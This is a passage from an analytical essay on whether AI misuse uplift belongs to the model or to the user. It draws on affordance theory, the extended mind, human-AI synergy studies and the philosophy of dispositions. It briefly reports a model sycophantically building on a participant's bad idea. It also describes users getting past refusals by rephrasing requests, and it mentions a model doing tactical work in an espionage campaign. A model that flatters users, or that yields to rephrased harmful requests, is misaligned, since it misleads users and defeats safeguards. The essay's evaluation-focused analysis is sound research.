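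The difficulty of a task is also harder to measure than the height of a step. We can measure a step before anyone tries to climb it, but we usually have to estimate a task's difficulty from how often people succeed. That is possible for exam questions, which thousands of people can try, but not for an attack that nobody has attempted.

It is also unclear which success rate should count as the limit. Franchak and Adolph (2014) complain that definitions of the critical point vary so much that studies are hard to compare. Some researchers, for instance, use the largest step a person can climb, while Warren used the height that people judged climbable half the time. For misuse, a 50% threshold would be far too strict, because an attacker with a 10% chance of success on each of ten independent attempts has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

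### A property or a relation

Gibson's followers disagree about whether an affordance belongs to the object alone or to the object and the animal together. The psychologist Michael Turvey holds that an affordance is a property of the environment, a disposition much like solubility. Climbability belongs to the stairs, and the animal contributes a matching property, which Turvey calls an effectivity. When both are present in the right circumstances, the action takes place.

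*Affordances as Properties of the Animal-Environment System* (2003) argues that this definition leaves the animal out of the affordance and proposes that affordances belong to the animal and its environment as one system. The philosopher Anthony Chemero rejects Turvey's view for a different reason. A disposition always shows itself in the right conditions, as salt always dissolves in enough warm water, but a person who can climb stairs sometimes trips. Chemero concludes that abilities are not dispositions, and that an affordance is a relation between an animal's abilities and features of its surroundings. Koutamanis (2025) summarizes this relation as real and perceivable, but not a property of either the animal or its surroundings.

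Turvey's best reply is that a trip shows that the circumstances weren't right, perhaps because a shoelace was undone. This saves the theory, but if we can tell which circumstances were right only after seeing whether the person tripped, the theory no longer predicts anything. According to *The History and Philosophy of Ecological Psychology*, Chemero's view brings in a standard of success and failure, which fits poorly with Gibson's idea that natural laws, such as those of optics, let animals perceive affordances directly.

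The dispute matters less for uplift than we might expect. A conditional treatment effect is an average, so it already allows for a capable user who fails a third of the time. Turvey could treat the effect as a property of the model, with the user's abilities among the conditions, and Chemero could treat it as a property of the model and user together. If a novice spends six months learning to use AI and then gains more from the same model, Turvey would say that the novice has acquired the abilities to match affordances the model always had, while Chemero would say that a new affordance has appeared. Both would need a new trial to measure the gain.

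### What users notice

Warren's participants were good judges of what they could climb. People are much worse at judging what a model does for them. METR's programmers believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Gibson discusses two mistakes of this kind. A person who walks into a closed glass door has seen an opening that wasn't there, and the programmers likewise saw a benefit that wasn't there. Babies often refuse to crawl onto a sheet of strong glass over a drop, although it would hold them, and novices made the same kind of mistake when they rejected a model's correct answers.

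Gibson held that an affordance exists whether or not anybody notices it. Donald Norman, who brought the term into design with *The Psychology of Everyday Things* (1988), was more interested in what people perceive, because a feature that nobody notices doesn't help them. He later complained about designers who claim to have "added an affordance" when they have drawn a button. He considered the drawing a symbol that works only for people who know the convention.

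A chat window shows users very little of what a model can do. The same empty box accepts a question, a photograph or a thousand lines of code, which may be one reason many people in the laboratory trial never uploaded an image. Researchers who want to know the most a model could offer have to make users aware of its abilities. They could, for instance, tell a random half of the participants that the model can read photographs of failed experiments. Any difference in results between the halves would show how much uplift people were missing because they hadn't noticed that ability.

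In *How Artifacts Afford*, the sociologist Jenny Davis (2020) asks how strongly an object affords something and for whom. She uses six verbs as shorthand for how a design makes actions easier or harder: artifacts request, demand, encourage, discourage, refuse and allow. A seat-belt chime requests that the driver buckle up, while a car that won't start until the belt is fastened demands it. Requests and demands start with the artifact, whereas encouraging, discouraging and refusing are responses to something the user is trying to do. Allowing covers actions that the artifact neither favours nor hinders.

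Which verb applies depends on three conditions: whether the person knows what the object can do (perception), whether they have the physical and mental skill to use it (dexterity), and whether social norms and institutions support their using it (legitimacy). Stairs "allow" most people to reach the next floor but "refuse" someone in a wheelchair.

Davis's framework helps to describe safeguards more precisely than the usual vocabulary, in which they either work or fail. The same message declining to help may "refuse" a beginner, who gives up, but only "discourage" someone who knows how to rephrase the request. Legitimacy matters too, since a developer may give an approved research institute answers that it withholds from an anonymous account. The three conditions therefore suggest which columns a table of conditional effects should have, but not which numbers belong in them. "Discourage" covers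 both a safeguard that stops 5% of attempts and one that stops 95%, and only a trial can distinguish them.

### The person and the gun

Philosophers of technology have used the example of a gun to argue about users and tools. Bruno Latour (1994), in *On Technical Mediation*, rejects both the slogan "guns kill people", which makes the object responsible, and the reply "guns don't kill people, people kill people", which makes it irrelevant. He argues that picking up a gun changes both the person and the gun, and that together they make up a new agent, which he calls a citizen-gun or gun-citizen. The new agent may also have a new goal, a change Latour calls "translation". For example, someone who only wanted to hurt an enemy may want to kill him once armed.

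A critic can accept all the facts in this story and still deny that there is a new agent. The man can now do more and has changed his mind, but both are changes in him. A person holding a spoon can also do things that neither could do alone, and Latour's theory doesn't explain why the gun matters more. Latour would answer that he calls anything that affects what happens an agent, whether or not it has intentions. This answers the objection, but it also makes his claim more modest than it first sounds.

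The idea of translation is more useful, because it identifies something that most uplift trials miss. Suppose that n₀ people would attempt an attack without a model, each with a chance q₀ of success, and that n₁ people would attempt it with one, each with a chance q₁. The number of extra successes is

n₁q₁ − n₀q₀ = n₀(q₁ − q₀) + (n₁ − n₀)q₁

The first term is the uplift that trials measure, applied to people who would have tried anyway. The second comes from people who try only because they have the model. If 10 people with a 10% chance of success become 30 people with a 15% chance, expected successes rise from 1 to 4.5. Of that increase of 3.5, 0.5 comes from the original 10 people's better odds and 3 comes from the 20 new people.

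A trial that assigns everyone a task can't detect the second term. The trial in Kenya left people free to choose, and some of them did change what they tried. Among the weaker entrepreneurs, the assistant raised the share who mentioned discounts or advertising. No trial described so far has tested whether a model also leads people to attempt more harmful things. Researchers could study this safely by giving people a harmless open-ended project, with or without a model, and recording how ambitious their plans become.

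Peter-Paul Verbeek's *Moralizing Technology* (2011) develops a related idea called technological mediation. Verbeek argues that technologies shape how people see a situation as well as what they can do in it. His best-known example is the ultrasound scan in pregnancy, which shows the fetus as a possible patient and so makes expectant parents decide about its health, whether or not they wanted that role. He concludes that moral agency is spread across people and technologies.

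One reply is that the hospital, its screening policy and the law create the choice, and that the scanner would have no such effect without them. Verbeek can agree that these matter, since he claims that people and things shape each other, but this makes it hard to say how much each contributes. In Esvelt's study of an unfamiliar hazard, biologists who accepted a false claim from the model then overlooked considerations that depended on it. This is mediation in Verbeek's sense, because the model changed how they saw the problem. Their low scores showed the damage, but finding the cause required reading the conversations.

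In *Guns Don't Kill, People Kill*, Joseph Pitt (2014) argues that tools are neutral. He holds that values belong to people, who act on them, and that nobody can find a value by inspecting an artifact. Someone who takes a gun apart finds metal and springs. The people who designed it had values, but many people with conflicting aims contribute to any product, and nothing in the finished object shows whose values it supposedly contains.

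Critics of Pitt need only point out that a gun makes killing much easier than a pillow does, so a decision to hand out guns has predictable results. Pitt can accept this, because a tool may have large effects without containing values. His thesis is therefore compatible with any amount of misuse uplift. Access to a tool can make a large difference even though people do the killing, and a large treatment effect doesn't show that the tool is to blame.

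Both slogans sound plausible because each factor may be necessary. Suppose an angry man with a gun has a 60% chance of killing his enemy, the same man without a gun has a 5% chance, and a man with a gun but no wish to kill has none. Taking away the gun lowers the chance by 55 points, and taking away the wish lowers it by 60. These reductions add up to 115 points, though the original chance was only 60%. The result therefore can't be divided into a gun's share and a man's share, and the same is true of a model and its user whenever each multiplies the effect of the other.

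### When the AI is the one that acts

Several writers apply these ideas to AI, treating the person as the agent and the model as the object that offers affordances. *AI Thinking* (2024) advises people to compare AI tools by their "technological affordances" and to check how well these fit the intended use. It describes each tool as offering particular affordances, which makes it easy to forget that they vary with the user. *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) pays more attention to the user. It borrows the term "conversion factors" from the philosophy of justice, where it means whatever a person needs to turn a resource into a real benefit, such as the ability to ride for someone who has a bicycle. The paper asks which conversion factors the makers of an AI tool assume their users have. Designers of an uplift trial could ask the same question about their study, since running it in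 a fully equipped laboratory assumes that the user has one.

Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, argues that evaluations should trace how models, people and institutions influence one another over time instead of judging isolated outputs. That would capture effects that a trial with a fixed task misses, but it wouldn't produce a figure that a regulator could compare with a threshold.

In AI safety, "affordance" usually has a different meaning, in which the agent is the AI system. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, 2023) defines a system's available affordances as the resources and opportunities it has for affecting the world, such as internet access.

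| | Gibson's sense | Sharkey's sense |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | The person | The AI system |
| What provides the affordance | The model | Tools, internet access and the people the system can reach |
| Typical question | What can this person do with the model? | What can the system do in this deployment? |

Sharkey and colleagues use affordances to distinguish three kinds of capability. A system's absolute capabilities are everything it could do given any set of affordances. Its contextual capabilities are what it can do now, with the affordances it has. Its reachable capabilities also include what it could do with affordances it could obtain for itself. For example, a model that can't add two six-digit numbers but can browse the web could find a calculator. They recommend an audit before anyone expands a system's affordances, which they take to include the number of people it interacts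 with. Releasing a model to a million more people would therefore increase its affordances even if no existing user gained anything.

The definition is still in use. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, distinguish affordances from permissions, which are what a system is authorized to do with them. An assistant connected to an email account, for example, might have permission only to write drafts. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) scores the "action affordances" of a test scenario from 1, for a purely advisory conversation, to 10, for broad and direct power to act. The score depends on what the scenario makes available to the AI, whether or not the AI uses it.

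Confusing the two senses could lead to a serious mistake. A chatbot that corrects a biologist's protocol for growing a virus would score 1 on that scale, because it can only produce text, but in Gibson's sense it might afford that biologist a great deal. A company that removed a model's tools and announced that it had "limited the model's affordances" would have reduced the danger from the model acting on its own, but might have left misuse uplift from advice almost unchanged.

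Both senses can apply to the same event. Dussard, Clodic and Sarthou (2026), in *Agent-Exploitation Affordances*, follow Chemero in treating affordances as relations and extend the idea to agents that act through each other. In one of their examples, a robot gains the affordance of cutting a tomato because it can ask a human who can cut it. If we swap the roles, a novice who can't break into a network gains the affordance of doing so by asking an AI agent that can. The skill the novice needs is then asking. But the paper's notation records only whether such an affordance exists, so it would look the same for an agent that succeeds in 3 attacks out of 10 as for one that always succeeds.

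The eight-week laboratory trial can also be interpreted in both ways. In Gibson's sense, the models offered few affordances to people who didn't know what to ask or whether to believe the answer. In Sharkey's sense, inexperienced people were a poor resource for models that can't do lab work themselves. *From Protocol to Pipette* calls for experiments in which trained technicians carry out whatever the novice and the model decide. Such an experiment could separate these explanations. If success rates then rose sharply, the main obstacle had been the novices' lack of manual skill. If they stayed low, the problem was the decisions, and an attacker would gain little by hiring a technician.

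## Whether a person and a model form one capable system

Chemero places an affordance in the relation between a person and an object. On a bolder view, the two can form a single system, and the ability belongs to that system. The system of a novice and a chatbot might then be able to design a virus even if neither could alone. Two cases have shaped the debate about such systems. One is a man who relies on a notebook, and the other is a naval team working out its ship's position.

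### Otto's notebook

*The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) begins with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into slots. Players take about 1,000 milliseconds to rotate a shape by 90 degrees in their heads, but only about 300 to choose and press a button that rotates it on the screen. They often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, so the button helps them think as well as carry out a decision.

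Now suppose a future player has a brain implant that rotates shapes as fast as the computer does. Most of us would count the implant's work as part of the player's thinking. Clark and Chalmers see no important difference between the implant and the button except that one is inside the skull, and treating that difference as decisive would assume the answer. They conclude that something outside the head is part of a person's thinking if it does a job we would call thinking inside the head. Philosophers call this the parity principle.

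Clark and Chalmers then extend the argument from thinking to beliefs. Inga wants to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address and walks there too. We say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Since the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, Clark and Chalmers say the same of him. (A footnote says that they are listed in order of how strongly they believe the thesis.)

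Clark and Chalmers name four features that make Otto's case clear, though they are unsure whether the last is necessary. The table applies these features to two chatbot users.

| Feature | Otto | Novice with a chatbot for one afternoon | Practised daily user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant | Yes | Only that afternoon | Often |
| Can get the information easily | Yes | Only after working out what to ask | Usually |
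| Accepts the information automatically | Yes | Depends on the person | Depends on the person |
| Accepted it in the past and stored it for that reason | Yes | No | Only for saved material |

The novice is like a tourist who looks something up once in a guidebook. Clark and Chalmers say we would be much less likely to credit such a person with a standing belief. They also doubt that the internet would qualify, except for someone "unusually computer-reliant, facile with the technology, and trusting". That description fits some daily chatbot users fairly well.

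But trust doesn't always grow with skill. In the conversations that Potts and Sudhof analysed, fluent users questioned the AI's answers, while the least fluent tended to accept them. So a skilled user may consult a model constantly and still be less like Otto than a credulous beginner is. Both users mostly lack the fourth feature, because a chatbot usually produces new text that nobody has accepted before.

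Philosophers often call requirements of this kind "trust and glue". Oliveira (2025) proposes maintainability as a new criterion in *Rethinking Human-AI interactions through the maintainability*. Maintainability does seem to matter, because a developer can change a chatbot overnight or close the user's account, whereas Otto's notebook stays as he left it. Clark does not regard extending our minds with generative AI as good or bad in itself, but he worries that it leaves people vulnerable if the service becomes unavailable.

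Meeting Clark and Chalmers's conditions for an extended mind doesn't necessarily make a person more capable. They imagine a twin of Otto who has written 51st Street in his notebook by mistake. The twin meets every condition but walks to the wrong place. The biologists in Esvelt's study who accepted a model's false claim were in a similar position. If Clark and Chalmers are right, a person can extend their mind and still have negative uplift.

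### A ship's position

Hutchins (1995), in *Cognition in the Wild*, studied navigation on a US Navy ship and treated the whole team, with its instruments, as the thing that thinks. Blomberg, in *Do socio-technical systems cognise?*, summarizes how the team works. Near land, it has to mark the ship's position on a chart every few minutes, which takes about five people. Two of them, called bearing takers, look at landmarks through telescopic sights and report each landmark's direction as a number by telephone. A recorder logs the numbers, and a plotter uses them to draw lines on the chart that cross at the ship's position.

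The navigation team's information begins as a view through a telescope and becomes a number, a spoken message, a written entry and finally a pencil line. Hutchins describes this as a computation, carried out by passing representations from one medium to the next. Each step is easy for the person who does it, and nobody does them all. One person usually navigates alone in the open sea, but Seifert and Hutchins's *Learning from Error* explains that the work near land may be too much for any individual. The team's advantage over one person therefore depends partly on the time limit.

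Seifert and Hutchins found that the navigation teams made many errors but caught nearly all of them. A bearing that is one degree off, taken on a landmark five nautical miles away, shifts the line on the chart by about 160 metres. Two lines would still cross somewhere, so nobody would notice the error. The plotter therefore draws three lines, which form a small triangle, and a wrong bearing makes the triangle larger. A user can check a model's answer in a similar way by asking a second and third model the same question, although models trained on similar data may make the same error.

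To catch an error, a person has to be able to see it, know what to expect and be paying attention. Sailors on naval navigation teams start by taking bearings and move on to recording and plotting, so the plotter has already done the earlier jobs and knows how they go wrong. Nobody seems to have planned this advantage. A novice who asks a chatbot for a laboratory protocol lacks that experience, because they come in at the end of a process they have never carried out themselves.

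One could apply the same method to a chat transcript by following the information from step to step and noting where it changes. The table shows this for an invented case in which a beginner's cells are dying.

| Step | Form of the information | Possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| The beginner looks at the dish | A visual impression | Overlooks a change of colour |
| The beginner asks the model | "My cells look unhealthy" | Leaves out the colour and the temperature |
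| The model replies | A list of five possible causes | Omits the real cause or puts it last |
| The beginner chooses a cause | A decision | Picks the one that is easiest to fix |
| The beginner acts | A treated dish | Carries out the right step badly |

A success rate would count all these losses as the same failure, although they call for different remedies. A photograph might prevent the first two, but only practice at the bench would help with the last. The analysis should also record how the model influences the user. *Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI*, which applies distributed cognition to students, notes that a model's response may lead a student to reframe the problem.

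The transcript covers only the second and third steps. Seifert and Hutchins made audio and video recordings of the navigators, and a study of laboratory novices would need cameras at the bench as well as chat logs.

### Parts and tools

The philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa accuse defenders of the extended mind of confusing coupling with constitution. Two things are coupled when each affects the other, but that doesn't make one part of the other. A driver responds to every bend in a road, but the road is not part of the driver's mind. Likewise, a chatbot might affect everything a novice does without being part of the novice's thinking.

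Adams and Aizawa accept that a navigation team with its instruments computes something. As Blomberg reports, they deny that this is cognition, because they think the processes with the distinguishing marks of cognition all happen in brains, though this could have been otherwise. One proposed mark is that thoughts have meaning of their own, whereas the ink in Otto's notebook means "53rd Street" only because people have agreed how to read it.

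The best reply to the first charge is that Clark and Chalmers argue from the job the notebook does, not from coupling alone, and their conditions exclude most of the things that affect us. It also doesn't matter that a notebook can't think by itself, since a single neuron can't either. The second charge is harder to answer. *Situating Machine Intelligence Within the Cognitive Ecology of the Internet* describes a view on which inner and outer parts may be very different and still form one integrated process. On this view the notebook doesn't need to resemble a memory, but that doesn't settle whether something in the process must have meaning of its own.

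Robert Rupert has a simpler alternative, the "embedded" view. He thinks that people depend heavily on their surroundings when they think, and that we can't understand their thinking without studying how they use those surroundings. According to *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms*, this view differs from the extended view in denying that any of these outside resources is literally part of the person's mind.

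On the embedded view, Otto wants to visit the museum, believes that the address is in his notebook and looks it up. Clark and Chalmers object that this explanation takes "one step too many", because Otto always consults the notebook and always trusts it. They may be right about Otto, but a novice using a chatbot loses much of its help at that extra step, by asking the wrong question or rejecting a right answer. Treating the two as one mind would leave out the step we most want to understand, so Rupert's embedded view suits most participants in uplift trials better.

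Both sides usually assume that the person is at the centre of the system. Clark wrote in 2008 that cognition is "organism centered even when it is not organism bound". *Extended Cognition and the Internet* challenges this and considers "human-extended machine cognition", in which the human is the addition to the machine. The espionage campaign that Anthropic attributed to a Chinese group comes close to this, because Claude did most of the tactical work. But the people still chose the targets, which is a reason to treat them as the centre of the system.

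### What the claim about uplift needs

The claim that uplift depends on the user as well as the model doesn't require any of these views about minds. A researcher can compare what people achieve with and without a model, and doesn't need to decide whether the model is part of their minds.

Novices in the Scale AI study, for instance, were right about 17% of the time with models. Clark could credit this result to a system made up of the novice and the models, while Rupert could credit it to the novice, who used them. Both would expect the same result if the experiment were repeated, and they could agree that a different user might gain more. To refute the claim about uplift, a critic would have to show in trials that the gain stays the same whoever uses the model, and the coupling objection has no bearing on whether it does.

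We can also call the pair capable without saying that it has a mind. An orchestra can play a symphony that no single violinist can play, and we don't conclude that the orchestra has thoughts. Blomberg separates several claims that people often treat as one, including that a team computes, that thinking extends beyond the skull, and that a team is an agent. He finds the last claim contentious, but a safety evaluation doesn't depend on it, because we can know what a pair can do without deciding whether the pair is an agent.

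The dispute does matter in practice for choosing a baseline. Clark and Chalmers say that removing the external part of a coupled system lowers its competence, much as removing part of the brain would. If a trial takes AI away from people who use it every day, the comparison group may do worse than people who never had it, as the students in Turkey did. Suppose that a regular user succeeds 40% of the time with a model and 10% just after losing it, while a similar person who never relied on one succeeds 20% of the time. The uplift is then 30 or 20 percentage points, depending on the comparison. If the user were an attacker, closing their account would immediately lower their success rate by 30 points, although the model had added only 20 overall.

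### When pairs beat the better partner

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested whether a person and an AI together do better than either alone. It combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, which gave 370 comparisons. "Human augmentation" means that people with AI do better than people alone, which is what uplift means here. "Human–AI synergy" means that the pair also does better than the AI alone.

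The measure, Hedges' g, is the difference between two mean scores divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. Pairs beat humans alone by 0.64 (interval 0.53 to 0.74) but fell short of the better partner alone by 0.23 (interval 0.07 to 0.39). If scores follow a bell curve, the average pair's score would be higher than about 74% of the scores of people working alone, but higher than only about 41% of the better partner's scores.

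The result depended on which partner was better alone. Pairs beat both partners when the human was better (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Pairs also did relatively better at creating something, such as a text or an image, than at choosing from fixed options. For creative tasks g was 0.19, but with only 34 comparisons the interval ran from −0.09 to 0.48.

Two tasks from a single set of experiments show the pattern. The interface and the accuracy of the AI were the same in both.

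| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI | Uplift (points) | Pair minus better partner (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 | −4 |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 | +9 |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI. A rough calculation, which assumes that people's errors are unrelated to the AI's, supports this. When exactly one of the two was right, the pair chose the right answer about 60% of the time for hotel reviews and 86% for birds. With the reviews, people would have done better by always siding with the AI, which would have been right in 69% of those cases.

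Uplift was larger for the hotel reviews, although the pair did worse there than the AI alone. A person can therefore gain a lot from a model even when the pair does no better than the better of the two alone. We would expect this of many novices, since the Scale AI participants also gained a great deal while scoring below the best model on most task sets. A lack of synergy is not reassuring about misuse, because it may mean only that the attacker would have done even better by interfering less.

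Most of the AI in those experiments was not generative. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI with 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 (interval 0.45 to 0.61). Only 171 of the comparisons included the AI working alone, and in these the pair did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.35 (interval 0.18 to 0.52). Excluding the outlying experiments reduces this shortfall to 0.20.

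AI agents did the searching, reading and extraction for this analysis, and humans checked only 30 papers at each stage. Smaller experiments reported larger gains over people working alone, which can happen when disappointing results go unpublished, so the estimate of 0.53 may be too high. Even so, the pattern closely matches the one from 2024, although almost none of the studies are the same.

In the 2026 analysis, pairs did better when the human and the AI handled different parts of the task, as members of a navigation team do. They also gained more over humans alone when the AI explained its answers. Neither factor made a significant difference in the 2024 analysis. The 2026 analysis did not correct for the number of factors it tested, and studies that divide the labour may differ from others in many ways, so both findings need an experiment to confirm them.

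People may also need a chance to find out when the AI is wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examines the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. Participants typically answered about 30 questions in one session, and only 10 papers included conditions in which they learned the right answers as they went. When the AI explained its answers but people got no such feedback, pairs fell short of the better partner by 0.31. With both explanations and feedback, pairs beat the better partner by 0.30, though this estimate draws on only 24 comparisons and its interval includes zero. No study assigned feedback at random, so the difference could have other causes.

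If feedback helps, hackers should benefit more than novice biologists, because hackers see results much sooner. After trying a few dozen stolen passwords, a hacker may know which of the AI's claims to trust.

The 2024 analysis also left out any study that didn't report scores for the human alone, the AI alone and the pair. As Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge, it therefore doesn't cover tasks that a person and an AI can do only together. Such tasks are the strongest case for calling a pair one capable system. Laboratory work looks like a good candidate, because a chatbot can't do the physical work and a novice has little of the knowledge it requires. But complementary abilities are not enough. In the eight-week trial, the models alone could not have completed any of the core tasks, and novices with the models completed them slightly less often than novices without.

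## The objection that uplift belongs to the model after all

The argument that uplift depends on the user starts with two identical copies of a model, which share every property that belongs to the model alone. If one copy goes to a novice and the other to an expert, they may give different uplift, so uplift doesn't belong to the model alone. In Kenya, for example, the same assistant affected weaker and stronger entrepreneurs differently.

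Table salt illustrates a gap in this argument. A grain of salt dissolves in water and an identical grain in oil does not, but solubility in water is a property of both grains. Philosophers call solubility a disposition, a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions. On the simplest analysis, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) sets out, an object has a disposition if it would behave in that way under those conditions.

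Uplift may work the same way, as it would on Turvey's view of affordances. Let u be the type of user, as before, and let e stand for everything else that affects the result, including the interface, the time allowed, the task and the baseline. The uplift profile of a model M is then the function

t_M(u, e) = E[Y₁ − Y₀ | u, e]

In the invented trial, the profile is +8 points for novices, +15 for trained people and −5 for experts. Another copy of the same model would have the same profile, even if only experts ever used it. One could therefore say that the whole profile belongs to the model, and that each user only determines which entry applies.

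Even so, the profile need not belong only to the model. David Lewis's *Finkish Dispositions* (1997) describes paired dispositions, in which two things are each disposed to respond to the other and jointly produce a result. For example, salt is disposed to dissolve in water, and water is disposed to dissolve salt. Similarly, a model may be disposed to help a certain kind of novice, and that novice may be disposed to benefit from it. Riedl and Weidmann attributed this second disposition to the user when they measured people's ability to work with AI.

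### A key and its lock

Lewis also held that exact duplicates have the same dispositions under the same laws of nature. Dispositions would then be intrinsic, meaning they depend only on the object itself. The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker offered a possible counterexample. His key can open his front door, but it loses that power if somebody changes the lock, even though the key is unchanged.

George Molnar replies that the key only ever had the power to open locks of a certain type, and it keeps that power. Jennifer McKitrick argues that this reply fails and that many dispositions are extrinsic, meaning an object can have one while a perfect duplicate lacks it. Her examples, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, include weight, vulnerability and visibility. The same suitcase weighs less on the Moon, and a town becomes more vulnerable when the fleet that protects it sails away.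 Seungbae Park disagrees in *Against Extrinsic Dispositions*. He proposes that an object has a disposition if it would interact with another object in a certain way under a certain condition, and argues that this definition is simpler than McKitrick's.

Like the key's power, uplift can change while the model stays the same. Suppose that novices succeed 2% of the time with the internet alone and 10% of the time with a certain model, an uplift of 8 percentage points. Another company then releases a free model that lets novices succeed 9% of the time without the first model. The first model's uplift falls to 1 percentage point, although its weights, the numbers set during training, have not changed.

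Molnar could reply that novices still score 8 points higher with the model than they did with the old internet. That is true, and the profile is still a property of the model because it lists the baseline among the conditions. But a regulator wants to know what the model adds to the resources people have now, and that can change without any change to the model.

The baseline matters less when we compare two models. For the same users under the same conditions, Y₀ cancels out:

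uplift of model A − uplift of model B = Y₁ with A − Y₁ with B

So what novices could do unaided doesn't affect which of two models helps them more. But the ranking may be different for experts. In RAND's third scenario, the ordinary team with LLM B did better than the one with LLM A, while the inexperienced team with LLM A did better than the one with LLM B. There was only one team for each combination of model and experience level, so this could easily be luck. If such reversals are real, though, even ranking models requires specifying who uses them.

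The objection therefore holds for the profile but not for any single uplift figure. To get one number from the profile, someone has to choose a user and a set of conditions, or decide how much each user counts in an average, and the model's weights don't determine that choice. A single number would describe the model fully only if everyone gained the same amount under all conditions. Chemists often quote one figure for the solubility of salt, about 36 grams in 100 grams of water at room temperature. They can do this because pure water is the same everywhere, but two laboratories cannot recruit the same "standard novice".

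### A number for the model that isn't uplift

A model might still have a number of its own that helps to predict uplift. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes evaluations that separate the properties of an AI system from those of the task, and predict performance from the system's capability and the task's difficulty. We could add the user in a similar way. If κ is again a person's ability with AI, d the difficulty of the task and v a number for the model, then

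log-odds of success with AI = v + κ − d

If this formula fitted the data, v would be a property of the model alone, and a model with a higher v would be more useful to everybody. But v would not be uplift, because raising v by 1 would take one person from a 2% chance of success to about 5%, and another from 50% to 73%.

The formula also assumes that whatever makes a model better for one user makes it better for all, which may be false. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* distinguishes capabilities, where more is always better for performance, from propensities, where both too much and too little can do harm. One of its examples of a propensity is sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A single value of v cannot capture this trait, because a model that readily goes along with its user may save time for an expert with a sound plan but harms a beginner with an unworkable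 one. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, elaborated on a participant's bad idea without pointing out the problem.

### What a model can do and what people can do with it

Some of the disagreement comes from confusing uplift with capability. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, distinguish "M is able to do X" from "U is able to do X using M", where M is a model and U a user. Inexperienced programmers might be able to create malware using a model even if the model can't create it itself. The paper analyses claims about models and leaves claims about users to another paper.

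A model can get the right result without being able to do the task. Suppose somebody tells a model to answer 57 whatever the question, and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The answer is correct, but the model has only followed the instruction. Harding and Sharadin therefore propose a conditional analysis, on which a model is able to do X if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds at X whenever the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at doing X. They describe such a model as "trying" to do X, without claiming that models have intentions.

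To test whether a model is trying to add, an evaluator changes the question in two ways. Replacing 23 with 24 should change the answer, and replacing "what is" with "what is the sum of" should not. The model that was told to say 57 fails the first check. The evaluator then gives the model many questions under several sets of conditions, discards outputs that were not attempts, and sees whether the model reliably succeeds on the rest under at least one set.

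The background conditions include the wording of the prompt, the method of choosing each word of the output, and any content filters. One favourable set is enough for the model to have the capability, so a clumsy prompt doesn't count against it. Capability in this sense belongs to the model because the definition excludes a poor user's mistakes, but those mistakes do reduce uplift. The *ChatBench* users who missed a question that GPT-4o alone always got right had a capable model but got no benefit from it.

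Refusals show the difference between capability and uplift even more clearly. Suppose a model receives 100 dangerous questions, refuses 90 and answers nine of the other ten correctly. Its raw score is 9%. Harding and Sharadin would discard the refusals, leaving a success rate of 90%, though they warn against firm conclusions when a model attempts only a narrow range of questions. A user who accepts every refusal gets nine correct answers, while one who rephrases each refused question until the model responds might get 90. If neither could have answered any of the questions alone, the first gains 9 percentage points and the second might gain 90, even though the model's capability is the same for both.

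On this account, safety training mostly makes a model less likely to attempt harmful tasks and leaves the underlying ability in place. A perfect content filter would likewise leave the model's general ability intact but remove its ability in that deployment. Philosophers call this "masking", and their usual example is a fragile glass wrapped in packing material. Some hold that the glass is still disposed to break when struck, while others, including Sungho Choi, hold that it is now disposed only to break when struck without the packing. A safety team can avoid this dispute by reporting uplift both with and without the filter.

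Harding and Sharadin acknowledge a harder case, in which training works so well that no prompt can make the model attempt a harmful task. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, yet we would want to say that it has lost the ability. This puzzle doesn't arise for uplift, because someone who can never get the model to attempt the task gains nothing from it on that task.

A critic could still try to turn uplift into a capability by treating "helping novices to grow a virus" as something a model can or can't do. The conditional analysis allows this, because evaluators choose what counts as success. But the description of the capability now mentions novices, and a model might be able to help them but not experts. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025), which cites the same definition of capability, notes that the implications of an evaluation may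 depend on the context in which people use the system. *Position* (2025) says evaluators should state what a higher score is supposed to mean, because different theories of capability measure things that are not directly comparable. Evaluators who find that a model can troubleshoot virology experiments, and then conclude that it gives uplift in virology, have switched from one measure to another.

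### Planning for the worst case

A safety team might accept all of this but reply that it needs to test only the worst case. If the model alone can't do something dangerous, or if the most skilled user can't do it with the model's help, the team could ignore everyone else. This would be much cheaper than testing many kinds of people.

The model-alone score is an upper limit on what people achieve with the model only if they don't improve on its work. Let M be the model-alone score, f the share of its wrong answers that a user fixes, and w the share of its right answers that the user wrongly changes. Then

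score with the model = M × (1 − w) + (1 − M) × f

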